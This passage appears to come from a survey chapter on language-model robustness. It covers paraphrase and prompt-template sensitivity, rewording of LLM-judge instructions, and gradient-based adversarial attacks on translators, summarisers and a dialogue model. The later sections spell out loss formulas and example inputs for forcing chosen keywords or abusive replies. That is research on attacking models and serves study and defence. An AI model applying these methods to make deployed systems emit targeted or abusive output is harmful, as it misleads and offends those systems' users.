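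## Experiments that reword the question

Unlike a typing error, a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a question and rearrange the whole sentence, yet a reader would still give the same answer. Researchers use paraphrases to test how much a model's answer depends on wording alone. Some report that wording decides a large share of individual answers, while others attribute most of the apparent effect to poor scoring.

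Researchers disagree partly because they reword different parts of the prompt. Some reword the question itself, while others reword only the template around it, which is the set of standing instructions, such as a request to reply with the letter of the correct option.

### Building a paraphrase test

The main danger in such a test is drift in meaning, as when a rewrite of a maths problem drops the words "at least". Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tried to exclude drift in four steps:

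1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several versions of each question. Each request includes a hint, either to vary the structure (reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive) or to adopt a tone such as formal, casual or polite.
2. A program counts the words that a version shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. It keeps only versions that score below 0.8, which removes near-copies.
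3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions ask the same thing and make the same assumptions.
4. A smaller model, trained on language inference, checks that the original implies the new version and that the new version implies the original. The check has to run both ways because "the red car stopped" implies "the car stopped", so a one-way check could miss a lost detail.

Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs meant exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic filters on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the test.

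The 13 models in the study answered with greedy decoding, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer. For factual questions, four of the models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed. For maths, a program converted each answer to a standard form and compared it with the solution, so 0.25 and 1/4 counted as equal.

### Counting changed answers

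Suppose that a model receives one question in nine wordings, the original and eight paraphrases. It gets the original and two of the paraphrases wrong and the other six right. The most common label is therefore "correct". Faghih and colleagues use several measures, and each treats this case differently:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the label on the original wording differs from the most common label. This question counts as a mismatch.
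- The flip rate has two directions. One is the share of originally correct questions for which "correct" is no longer the most common label, and the other is the share of questions that move the opposite way, as this one does.
- The share of conflicting sets covers every question that receives at least two different labels, including this one.
- Accuracy on at least one wording counts this question as a success.
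- Accuracy on all wordings counts it as a failure.

The table gives results, in percent, for some of the models. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Correct in every wording | Mismatch rate |
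|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 77.8 | 71.4 | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 23.1 |

Average accuracy changed little. Across all models and tests, accuracy on the original wording usually differed from the average by at most 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers changed far more often, with a mismatch rate of up to 23% and conflicting answers in up to 47% of sets.

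Average accuracy is stable because gains and losses cancel. When the most common label replaced the original one in SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's answers went from right to wrong on about 4.3% of all questions and from wrong to right on about 4.4%. Faghih and colleagues use such gains to argue against a popular explanation, that models have memorised public test questions and fail only when the familiar wording changes. Memorisation could explain why a model loses correct answers after the change, but hardly why it gains them.

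### What the headline figures include

A mismatch on a factual test can also be a change between answering and not answering, because "not attempted" is a third label. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the flip rates imply that about 11% of questions changed between correct and not correct. The rest of its 23% mismatch rate came from changes between a wrong answer and no answer. The same model produced conflicting labels for 47% of the SimpleQA questions but answered only 1% correctly, so rewording mostly changed whether it tried to answer. MATH-500 has no third label, so every mismatch there is a change between right and wrong. The smallest Qwen-3 model also reached a 23% mismatch rate on that test, which had only 152 problems.

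The 47% figure for conflicting sets may be too low. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of GSM8K problems in their original wording and 70% in every wording, so at least 24% of its sets must contain both a right and a wrong answer, but the study's summary table lists this share as 15%.

Accuracy on all wordings has its own weakness, because a single bad paraphrase can count against the model. The annotators disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, and each problem had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If the disputed paraphrases were spread randomly, about half of the problems would have at least one. That alone could explain a fall from 94% to 70%. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%, and they reported that a substantial gap remained between the best and worst wordings.

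The mismatch rate is a safer measure because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes which label is most common. Under the stricter filter, it stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Drift may therefore account for a third to a half of the small effect in the two stronger models, but very little of the larger effect in GPT-3.5.

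Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent than smaller ones. Long step-by-step reasoning improved consistency on average, but the benefit depended on the task. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3, turning on reasoning reduced the mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA and from 4.8% to 2.8% on GSM8K, but increased it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. This may be because reasoning helps a model work out an answer but cannot supply a fact it never learned. Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions lead to different computations inside the model. Testing this would require tracing the effect through the model's layers.

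### Asking the model to paraphrase first

In some cases, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording was 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret this gap as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely because even a model that knows the answer is a city has thousands of cities to choose from. But a model may be choosing among only three or four plausible candidates, and it gets about nine attempts. If each wording had an independent 10% chance of success, nine wordings would produce at least one correct answer 61% of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model knew it.

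The gap led to a remedy that needs no extra training, unlike methods that train a model to answer consistently. The model first writes several paraphrases of the user's question, then uses them as context for a single answer. The table shows the effect, in percent, on a subset of SimpleQA for five of the seven models tested.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
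| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

Six of the seven models gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. For most of them, the method seems to work mainly by making the model answer more often. GPT-3.5 went from 9 correct answers in every 49 attempts to 12 in every 81, so a smaller share of its attempts were correct. Only GPT-4.1 gained correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

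### The case that scoring is to blame

Earlier studies reported that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. In a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, cited by Faghih and colleagues, changing only the format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Such large effects are surprising because developers train chat models on instructions in many forms, which should make the models less sensitive to wording.

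Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this instability came from the scoring. Many studies score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and counting the most probable as its choice, without looking at a written reply. If a template leads the model to begin with a full sentence, or to use numbers instead of letters, those probabilities may be a poor guide to the answer it would write. Other scoring programs search a written reply for a fixed pattern and mark a correct answer as wrong if it comes in another form.

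Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. GPT-4o wrote the templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but left the questions unchanged. The researchers scored the answers by the usual rigid methods where these existed, and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

The largest difference was for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 0.90. The standard deviation across the twelve templates was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 with the model judge.

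Model rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The average agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the ARC-Challenge results.

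On MATH, the exception among the benchmarks, scores from the rigid program were about as stable as those from a model judge. This program simplifies formulas and recognises equivalent expressions. Rigid scoring therefore does little harm when the program can recognise a correct answer in its different forms.

Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, either all twelve replies were correct or all twelve were wrong. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA.

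### Stable averages and unstable answers

According to the human check, 27% of the questions also received both right and wrong answers. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because a question would be counted here if the annotators misjudged just one of its twelve replies. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that wording makes little difference to whether an answer is correct.

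It is easy to square with a standard deviation of 0.005. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, and that a model's result is the same under every template for 900 of them, while each of the other 100 is a toss-up. The number of toss-ups it gets right then has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions

which is 0.005 of the test, the same as the figure for Gemma-2. Yet over twelve templates nearly all of those 100 questions would change at least once. In the human check, 14% of Gemma-2's questions on ARC-Challenge did.

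The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues reword the template and compare average scores, and they show convincingly that rigid scoring had exaggerated the swings. Faghih and colleagues reword the question and compare single answers, and bad scoring is unlikely to explain their result. They used model judges for the factual tests and, for maths, a program that recognises equal values in different forms. If the scoring is sound, someone choosing between two models can rely on the averages more than earlier studies implied, but the averages offer little reassurance to someone who asks one question once.

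In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. In one example, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The paper includes a small rewording test from October 2026, which again compares averages. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote all 285 questions. Two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and task constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. Both models passed 262 of the rewrites.

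Li and colleagues found no reliable shift in how often DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash or Kimi K3 chose the person or animal. The changes were −3.0, +2.1 and −1.1 percentage points, and all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. The interval for GLM ran from −4.8 to +9.1 points, so the test rules out a very large average shift but could have missed a moderate one. The test also cannot be used to count individual answers that changed because of the wording, since the models' output was partly random. Even with identical wording, each model gave both choices within four runs on more than a third of the scenarios.

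### Which kind of rewording matters depends on the task

An older measure compares templates and paraphrases directly. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compare the probability of a reply under the prompt that produced it with its probability under an equivalent prompt. Let x_1 to x_N be equivalent prompts, y_j the model's reply to x_j, and L_j the number of tokens in that reply. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is the average, over all pairs of different prompts i and j, of

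(1 / L_j) × | log( P(y_j given x_i) / P(y_j given x_j) ) |

The value is 0 if switching prompts does not change the probability of any reply. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the probability typically changes by a factor of two per token. Unlike accuracy, the measure distinguishes a model that always makes the same mistake from one that makes a new mistake each time.

For Llama-2 7B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the sensitivity was 1.12 for changes of template, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, it was 0.20 for changes of template, 0.25 for paraphrases and 0.15 for spelling errors. Changes of template had the largest effect on the multiple-choice test for all eight models, while paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended requests for six of them.

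This pattern helps explain why researchers who reworded different things reached different conclusions. But the measure uses probabilities, so the objection that Hua and colleagues later raised applies to it. If the second option is labelled "B" in one template and "(2)" in another, the probability of "B" falls sharply under the second template, even though the model may choose the same answer both times. Part of the value of 1.12 probably reflects such changes of format. The result for open-ended requests has a similar problem, because a reply can become less probable just because another wording of it has become more probable.

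### A diagnosis in the wrong format

An example from medicine includes both a formatting failure and a wrong diagnosis. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The prompt asks for the most likely of four diagnoses, in a fixed data format with a field named "answer". With the original wording, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the right format. After a change of vocabulary, it made the same diagnosis but renamed the field. After a change of sentence structure, it chose pulmonary oedema.

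A program that looks for the field "answer" would record two failures, though only one diagnosis was wrong. The renamed field could still matter in a hospital whose software depends on the original name, but a test should count it separately from a wrong diagnosis.

Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The models generally handled simple word substitutions and paraphrases but often failed after syntactic reordering or misleading additions. Medical training did not prevent these failures. In the studies of patients' messages described earlier, a change of tone could indicate a change in how urgently a patient needed care. The tone of an exam question carries no such information, so there is even less reason for the answer to change when the question is rephrased.

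However, the substitutions may not always preserve meaning. The program replaces each medical term with the candidate whose embedding is closest to it, which works for "fever" and "pyrexia". But Alkaeed also gives the example of replacing "auscultation" with "stethoscope". Auscultation means listening to the body, usually with a stethoscope, so the two words are related but not synonyms. A changed answer after such a substitution is not evidence of a fault.

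### Models used as judges

The remedy that Hua and colleagues recommend depends on another model acting as a judge, which also works from a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of rewording the judge's instructions. For example, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

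Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each original instruction. Five models then acted as judges under all five wordings, on tasks drawn from twelve datasets. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, almost to zero. They measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

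Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If judges choose between two equally common labels and agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.6.

For comparison, Subasic and colleagues had the models judge the same material five times with an identical prompt at a temperature near zero. Kappa was 0.89, so some judgements changed without any change in wording. Ten human annotators, who received the same reworded instructions as the models, reached a kappa of 0.80.

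When the prompts were reworded, average agreement among the models' judgements fell to 0.40 according to the main results table, or 0.24 according to the text. Both values are far below the human figure. With an identical prompt at a more ordinary temperature of 0.7, agreement was only 0.39. Rewording the instructions therefore reduced agreement about as much as random sampling at that temperature did.

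How far agreement fell depended on the task. It averaged 0.69 for judging whether evidence supports an answer, 0.47 for comparing an answer with a reference and 0.28 for rating open-ended replies from 1 to 10. Fleiss' kappa exaggerates disagreement on a 10-point scale because it counts a 7 and an 8 as full disagreement. But Krippendorff's alpha, which can account for the distance between scores, was also well below the human and fixed-prompt baselines. The reworded instructions were not perfectly equivalent. Annotators rated them 76 out of 100 for asking for the same evaluation, but people who followed them agreed far more than the models did.

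These results weaken the case for model judges but do not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues. Their judge did a relatively simple task, comparing a reply with a known answer, and used essentially the same instructions for all twelve templates of a benchmark. A lenient instruction might raise every score but would be unlikely to make twelve different scores look alike. The human check also supports their findings. Relying on one prompt is riskier when researchers use it to decide which of two models writes better replies. Subasic and colleagues found that a rewording sometimes reversed the ranking.

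### Predicting the worst wording

Subasic and colleagues looked for ways to recognise a bad wording in advance and found hardly any. Pairs of prompts with more similar meanings, as measured by embeddings, did not produce more consistent judgements. None of six features of wording, such as giving the judge a role or specifying the output format, consistently increased agreement across models.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They took 12,000 instructions and had a model write ten variants of each. Another model replied to all 132,000 versions, and a third scored every reply from 1 to 100. When an instruction's average score was higher, its scores also varied less between versions. They call this a scaling law, and the relationship accounted for 70% of the differences in average score. Technical terms and explicit commands were common in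 the instructions whose scores were both high and steady.

Arithmetic alone would produce much of that relationship. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 30, the single failure both lowers the average and increases the spread. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary. Only one of the five rewriting methods was a plain paraphrase. The others added irrelevant background, changed the style, made the request vaguer or inserted typing errors, and a vaguer request may deserve a different reply. The advice to write precisely is sensible, but replacing "check the inputs" with "validate function parameters" gives the model more information, so the benefit does not show that the model responds better to the same request.

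In 2024, Cao and colleagues had already given reason for caution about such advice with RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's performance across equivalent versions of the same request. According to Alkaeed's summary, even strong models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did substantially worse on their worst wording, and it was often unpredictable which wording that would be.

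Faghih and colleagues similarly measure how often a model answers a question correctly in every wording. On TruthfulQA, where rewording changed the meaning least often, GPT-4.1 answered 76% of questions correctly as originally worded but only 59% in every wording. The 59% is the worst case among about nine versions of each question, none chosen to make the model fail, and adding another could only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

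## Attacks that use gradients to change translations, summaries and replies

Most random edits to a text fail as attacks, so an attacker has to search for edits that work. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 possible single-word replacements, and the attacker would have to run the model once to test each. An attacker who can read the model's gradients can estimate the effects of all 600,000 with one forward and one backward pass. This makes it practical to search for inputs that ruin a translation, put a chosen word into a summary, make a dialogue model produce an insult, or keep a model writing long after it should have stopped.

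### Estimating the effect of a word swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) published the basic method as *HotFlip*. It starts from the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct output a lower probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so if the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39. For each word in the input, the gradient g gives the slope of the loss at that word's current embedding. Replacing the word moves the embedding from e_old to e_new. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by

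estimated change in loss = g · (e_new − e_old)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. At a given position, g · e_old is the same for every candidate, so the attacker needs only one such sum per word to rank the whole vocabulary.

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. In "The ferry leaves the north pier at nine on Sundays", the word "leaves" has the embedding (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, −1). Replacing it with "departs", whose embedding is (1.2, 0.9), gives an estimated change in the loss of 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.5. The loss is invented and curves downwards. Its true change, shown in the last column of the table, is the estimate minus 0.75 times the squared distance moved.

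| Candidate | Embedding | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| departs | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| reaches | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| lemons | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | 6.0 | 0 |

The estimate is nearly right for "departs", which is close to "leaves", but gets worse for words farther away. It ranks "lemons" far above the others, although "lemons" would not raise the loss and "reaches" would lower it. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and swapping one real word for another usually means moving far from that point.

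Attacks can reduce this error in several ways. *HotFlip* addresses a related problem, that each estimate assumes the rest of the text stays the same. It computes a new gradient after every edit and keeps several promising sequences of edits instead of only the best. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) ranks candidates by how closely the change in embedding points in the gradient's direction, so a larger change has no advantage. "Departs" would rank first here by that rule, since (0.2, −0.1) points in exactly the same direction as (2, −1). He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, rely on the gradient least, using it only to shortlist 100 words. They then run the model on each word and keep the one that works best.

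Ebrahimi and colleagues developed their method on programs that label texts. Their main target was a model that sorted news articles into four topics, processing the text one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about a South African township changed the model's label from World to Science and Technology. When the attack could change at most 10% of an article's characters, it succeeded on 98% of articles. People could still read the altered articles, which crowd workers sorted with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

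Whole-word swaps rarely worked when they had to preserve meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. A gradient makes it easy to find a damaging word, but it doesn't show whether the new word means the same as the old one.

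### Writing the aim as a loss

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) had to define success before they could attack text generators. In *Seq2Sick*, they report that changing a single word, chosen by the HotFlip method, altered 76% of summaries and 99% of translations. They consider this measure too easy, because an output counts as changed even if only one unimportant word differs, so they set two harder goals for their own attack.

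One aim is an output that differs from the original at every position. For position t of the original output, the attack compares the logit of the original word with the highest logit of any other word:

loss = sum over positions t of max( −ε, logit of the original word at t − highest other logit at t )

The attacker tries to lower this number, unlike the loss in HotFlip. In the example from the first section, "Why", "What" and "How" had logits 6, 4 and 3. If "Why" was the original word, its term is 6 − 4 = 2. Once another word has a higher logit than "Why", the term becomes negative and the model writes something else. The small margin ε stops the search from lowering the term further at a position that has already changed, so the search can focus on the other positions.

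The other aim is to plant chosen keywords anywhere in the output. For each keyword, the attack takes

the smallest value, over all positions t, of max( −ε, highest other logit at t − logit of the keyword at t )

Taking the smallest value means that the keyword needs the highest logit at only one position, whichever is easiest. This can fail with two keywords, because both may be closest to having the highest logit at the same position. Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask that, once one keyword has the highest logit at a position, sets the value there to infinity for the others. The others then need the highest logit at a different position.

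### Getting back to real words

An attacker can lower the value of either formula by using the gradient to adjust the input embeddings step by step, as in attacks on images. But the resulting embeddings usually don't match any real word, and the attacker can enter only real words. Cheng and colleagues tried replacing each embedding with the nearest real word after the search had finished, but none of the 100 news texts they tested made the model produce the chosen keywords.

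He and Glass had the same difficulty with a dialogue model trained on technical-support chats. When they could set the input embeddings freely, they made the model produce 95% of a list of ordinary target replies. When they pushed the input towards real words, the model produced 63% of them, but it produced none once that input was converted to actual words.

*Seq2Sick* therefore returns to real words at every step of the search, not just at the end. If δ_i is the change to the embedding of word i, the full quantity that the attack lowers is

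loss + λ1 × sum of the lengths of all δ_i + λ2 × sum of the distances from each altered embedding to the nearest real word

The last part discourages the search from entering regions where there are no words. The middle part, known as a group penalty, keeps the number of edited words small. The more common penalty, which squares each length, would favor small changes to many words. Moving ten words by 0.1 each would give a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while moving one word by 1 would give a penalty of 1. Under the group penalty, both give 1. At each step the method also shortens every δ_i by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is already shorter than that, so most words return to their original positions.

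### What the Seq2Sick success rates count

Cheng and colleagues attacked a summariser that turns the opening of a news story into a headline, and an English-to-German translator. Both were LSTM networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. The summariser's inputs, from the Gigaword news collection, averaged 30.1 words, and the translator's averaged 11.5. The BLEU score in the last column measures how similar the altered input is to the original, from 0 to 1.

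| Aim | Success | Words changed | Share of an average input | BLEU of the altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary different at every position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 7% | 0.828 |
| One keyword in the summary | 99.8% | 2.04 | 7% | 0.801 |
| Two keywords in the summary | 96.5% | 4.96 | 16% | 0.523 |
| Translation different at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 | 30% | 0.349 |
| One keyword in the translation | 100% | 1.8 | 16% | 0.705 |
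| Two keywords in the translation | 91.0% | 4.0 | 35% | 0.303 |
| Three keywords in the translation | 69.6% | 5.3 | 46% | 0.205 |

In the translation attacks, replacing 3.5 words out of 11.5 changes nearly a third of the sentence. In one published example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". The altered sentence has no sensible translation, so we would expect the German output to change.

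The attack on summaries uses a loose definition of success, although changing only two words in thirty makes it look more impressive. The new output must differ from the original at every position, but the two can still share words. If "milosevic orders army back to barracks" became "now milosevic orders army back to barracks", every word would move one place and the attack would count as a complete success. The published examples include a partial shift of this kind. Replacing "asia" with "lynn" changed an already poor summary, "asia 's leaders are a man of the world", to "a vision for the world", which also ends in "the world".

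Another example shows that a successful attack may leave the output correct. The input said that the Yugoslav president had ordered most of his army back to barracks and might therefore avoid a NATO attack. Replacing "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" removed the first point, and the summary switched to the second with "nato may not attack kosovo", which is a fair headline for what remained of the story.

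The keyword results have a different weakness, which is that the outputs partly reflected words the attack had inserted. To obtain "police arrest" in a summary about food shortages, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". Elsewhere it inserted "cops cops" into a sentence about the Russian president's illness. To get the German for "dog sits" into a translation about two men on a beach, it replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes". Cheng and colleagues observe that the inserted words and the keywords occur together in the training data. The models did make mistakes, since the story about food shortages involved no arrest. However, the loss does not prevent the attack from producing a German word by inserting its English equivalent.

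Cheng and colleagues ran 500 altered news texts through a sentiment classifier to check whether they had kept their meaning, and only 2.2% changed label. This is weak evidence, because texts with different meanings can have the same sentiment, as "The ferry leaves at nine" and "The bus leaves at ten" do. To check grammar, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability, and concluded that the sentences had kept their structure. The results are less favourable than Cheng and colleagues suggest, since on one of the news collections perplexity rose from 102 to 114 when the attack had to change every word of the summary, but to 352 when it had to make two chosen keywords appear.

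Cheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that text generators are harder to attack than image classifiers. Some target sentences appeared impossible to produce, and a reader can easily spot the changed words. Their success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against a Transformer than against an LSTM.

### Attacks that try harder to keep the meaning

*Seq2Sick* measures similarity with the translator's own embeddings, which are a poor guide to meaning. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, use the embeddings of a separate language model instead. Their attack lowers the sum of three quantities:

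- the log probability of the correct translation;
- the average distance between the old and new words, measured on the language model's embeddings;
- the language model's own loss on the altered sentence, which is high if the sentence reads unnaturally.

After each gradient step, the attack replaces every embedding with that of the nearest real word, which is usually the original word. It stops when the translation's BLEU score has fallen to 40% of its value before the attack, or after 500 rounds.

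Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested their attack, TransFool, on two Transformer translators, Marian and mBART50, from English into French, German and Chinese. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the translation's BLEU score by more than half. TransFool succeeded on 57.5% to 73.8% of sentences, compared with 24% to 36% for a version of Seq2Sick adapted to the same aim and 27% to 39% for the nearest-neighbour attack of Michel and colleagues. TransFool's successful inputs were also closer to the originals than Seq2Sick's, with a sentence-embedding similarity of 0.81 to 0.88 against 0.52 to 0.60.

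In one example, the original sentence describes Oregon as the most eager participant in an experiment that is enlisting 5,000 drivers. TransFool changed only "Oregon" to "Quebec". In the resulting French translation, Quebec is part of the country's biggest experiment and has 5,000 drivers. The translation correctly named Quebec, but it also dropped "the most eager", which was still in the input.

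The success rate is hard to interpret because the attack scores translations against the reference for the original sentence, so even the correct "Québec" counts as an error. One test used BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity, for both the source and the translation. The changed English scored 0.64 for similarity to the original, while translation quality fell from 0.73 to 0.32, a relative loss of 56%. Adding the similarity and the relative loss gives a success score S of 1.20, well above the threshold of 1, but part of the loss comes from changes that were translated correctly.

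Sadrizadeh and colleagues used two further tests to identify the real errors. The first translated sentences into French and back, as Lai and colleagues did, but without their extra check on the return translator. The original sentences came back with a similarity of 0.81 and the altered ones with 0.73. This difference suggests real damage, but much less than the comparison with the old reference does. In the second test, people rated French translations of the altered English sentences. On average, they preferred the old reference to the model's translation, even though the reference was written for the unaltered sentence. This is better evidence that the model had failed, but the survey was small, and the two raters' scores for the reference translations correlated only moderately, at 0.40.

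Raters gave the altered sentences 67.8 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, which on their scale meant roughly equivalent with some details different. The altered sentences' fluency score was 66.4.

An attacker can succeed without the target's gradients. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also built attacks using Marian and tested each new version of a sentence on mBART50 until mBART50 failed. This took an average of 23 to 36 queries per sentence and succeeded on 63% to 70% of sentences, a higher rate than the attack that used mBART50's own gradients. A rival black-box method needed over 1,200 queries. Attacks built on a translator into German also worked on translators into French, with a success rate of about 61%. The black-box comparison with Seq2Sick is uneven because Seq2Sick had to reuse sentences made for Marian without any feedback from the target.

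Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, planted a chosen keyword in the translations of more than 75% of sentences. They report that Seq2Sick did worse on the same task, so the 100% that Cheng and colleagues achieved with it depended on their models and on how much change they allowed. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) describes an attack in which a single added word makes the translator leave out a sentence, and reports that it worked well on several models and translation tasks.

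These success rates may not apply to current translators, since mBART50 dates from 2020 and Marian from 2018. Peters and Martins found newer models more robust to noise, but that finding does not cover adversarial inputs found by search.

### Does the output change more than the input?

*Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) reports more reassuring results. In most cases, when the researchers attacked Marian and mBART translators, the similarity between the original and altered translations fell by about as much as the similarity between the original and altered inputs.

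The table gives the first similarity minus the second, at each attack's best setting. The gradient attack uses the HotFlip method to replace word pieces. The BLEU-predicting attack adds layers to the model to estimate the quality of its translation, then follows the gradient of that estimate. The character attack scrambles letters without using gradients.

| Similarity measure | Gradient | BLEU-predicting | Scrambled characters |
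|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

If the model's original translation serves as the reference, the quality before the attack is 1, the loss of quality is 1 minus the second similarity, and S is 1 plus the difference in the table. By chrF, the gradient attack scores 1.13 and the scrambled characters score 1.25, so both pass the test. By paraphrase similarity, which compares sentence embeddings, they score 1.00 and 1.06. By BERTScore, which compares words using a language model, both score 0.99.

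The first three measures count matching words or characters, and the last two come from trained models. The two groups may give different results because a small edit can lead the translation model to a different but equally good wording. In one example, the gradient attack changed "miles to the gallon" to "miles to the ormoneon". The Russian translation then ended in the word for "hormone", which is a reasonable guess for a made-up word, and it also expressed "many more miles" differently. The second change lowers the BLEU score, although a reader would not consider it an error.

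Scrambled characters did best on four of the five measures, which agrees with Michel and colleagues' finding that only character swaps consistently passed their test. But the published example, "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", leaves only one of eight words intact, and the translator copied most of it into the Russian unchanged. Many human translators would also struggle with "ielsm", so this perturbation does not preserve the meaning.

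The two studies are compatible because Burnyshev and colleagues did not include TransFool in their comparison. Ordinary gradient swaps damage the translation little more than they damage the source. An attack that also uses a language model to choose plausible replacements causes some additional errors, though fewer than its success rate implies.

### Inputs that draw abusive replies

Some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input, such as a support assistant insulting its users. He and Glass therefore dropped the requirement that the input resemble an ordinary sentence, and asked whether any input would make a dialogue model produce a given abusive sentence.

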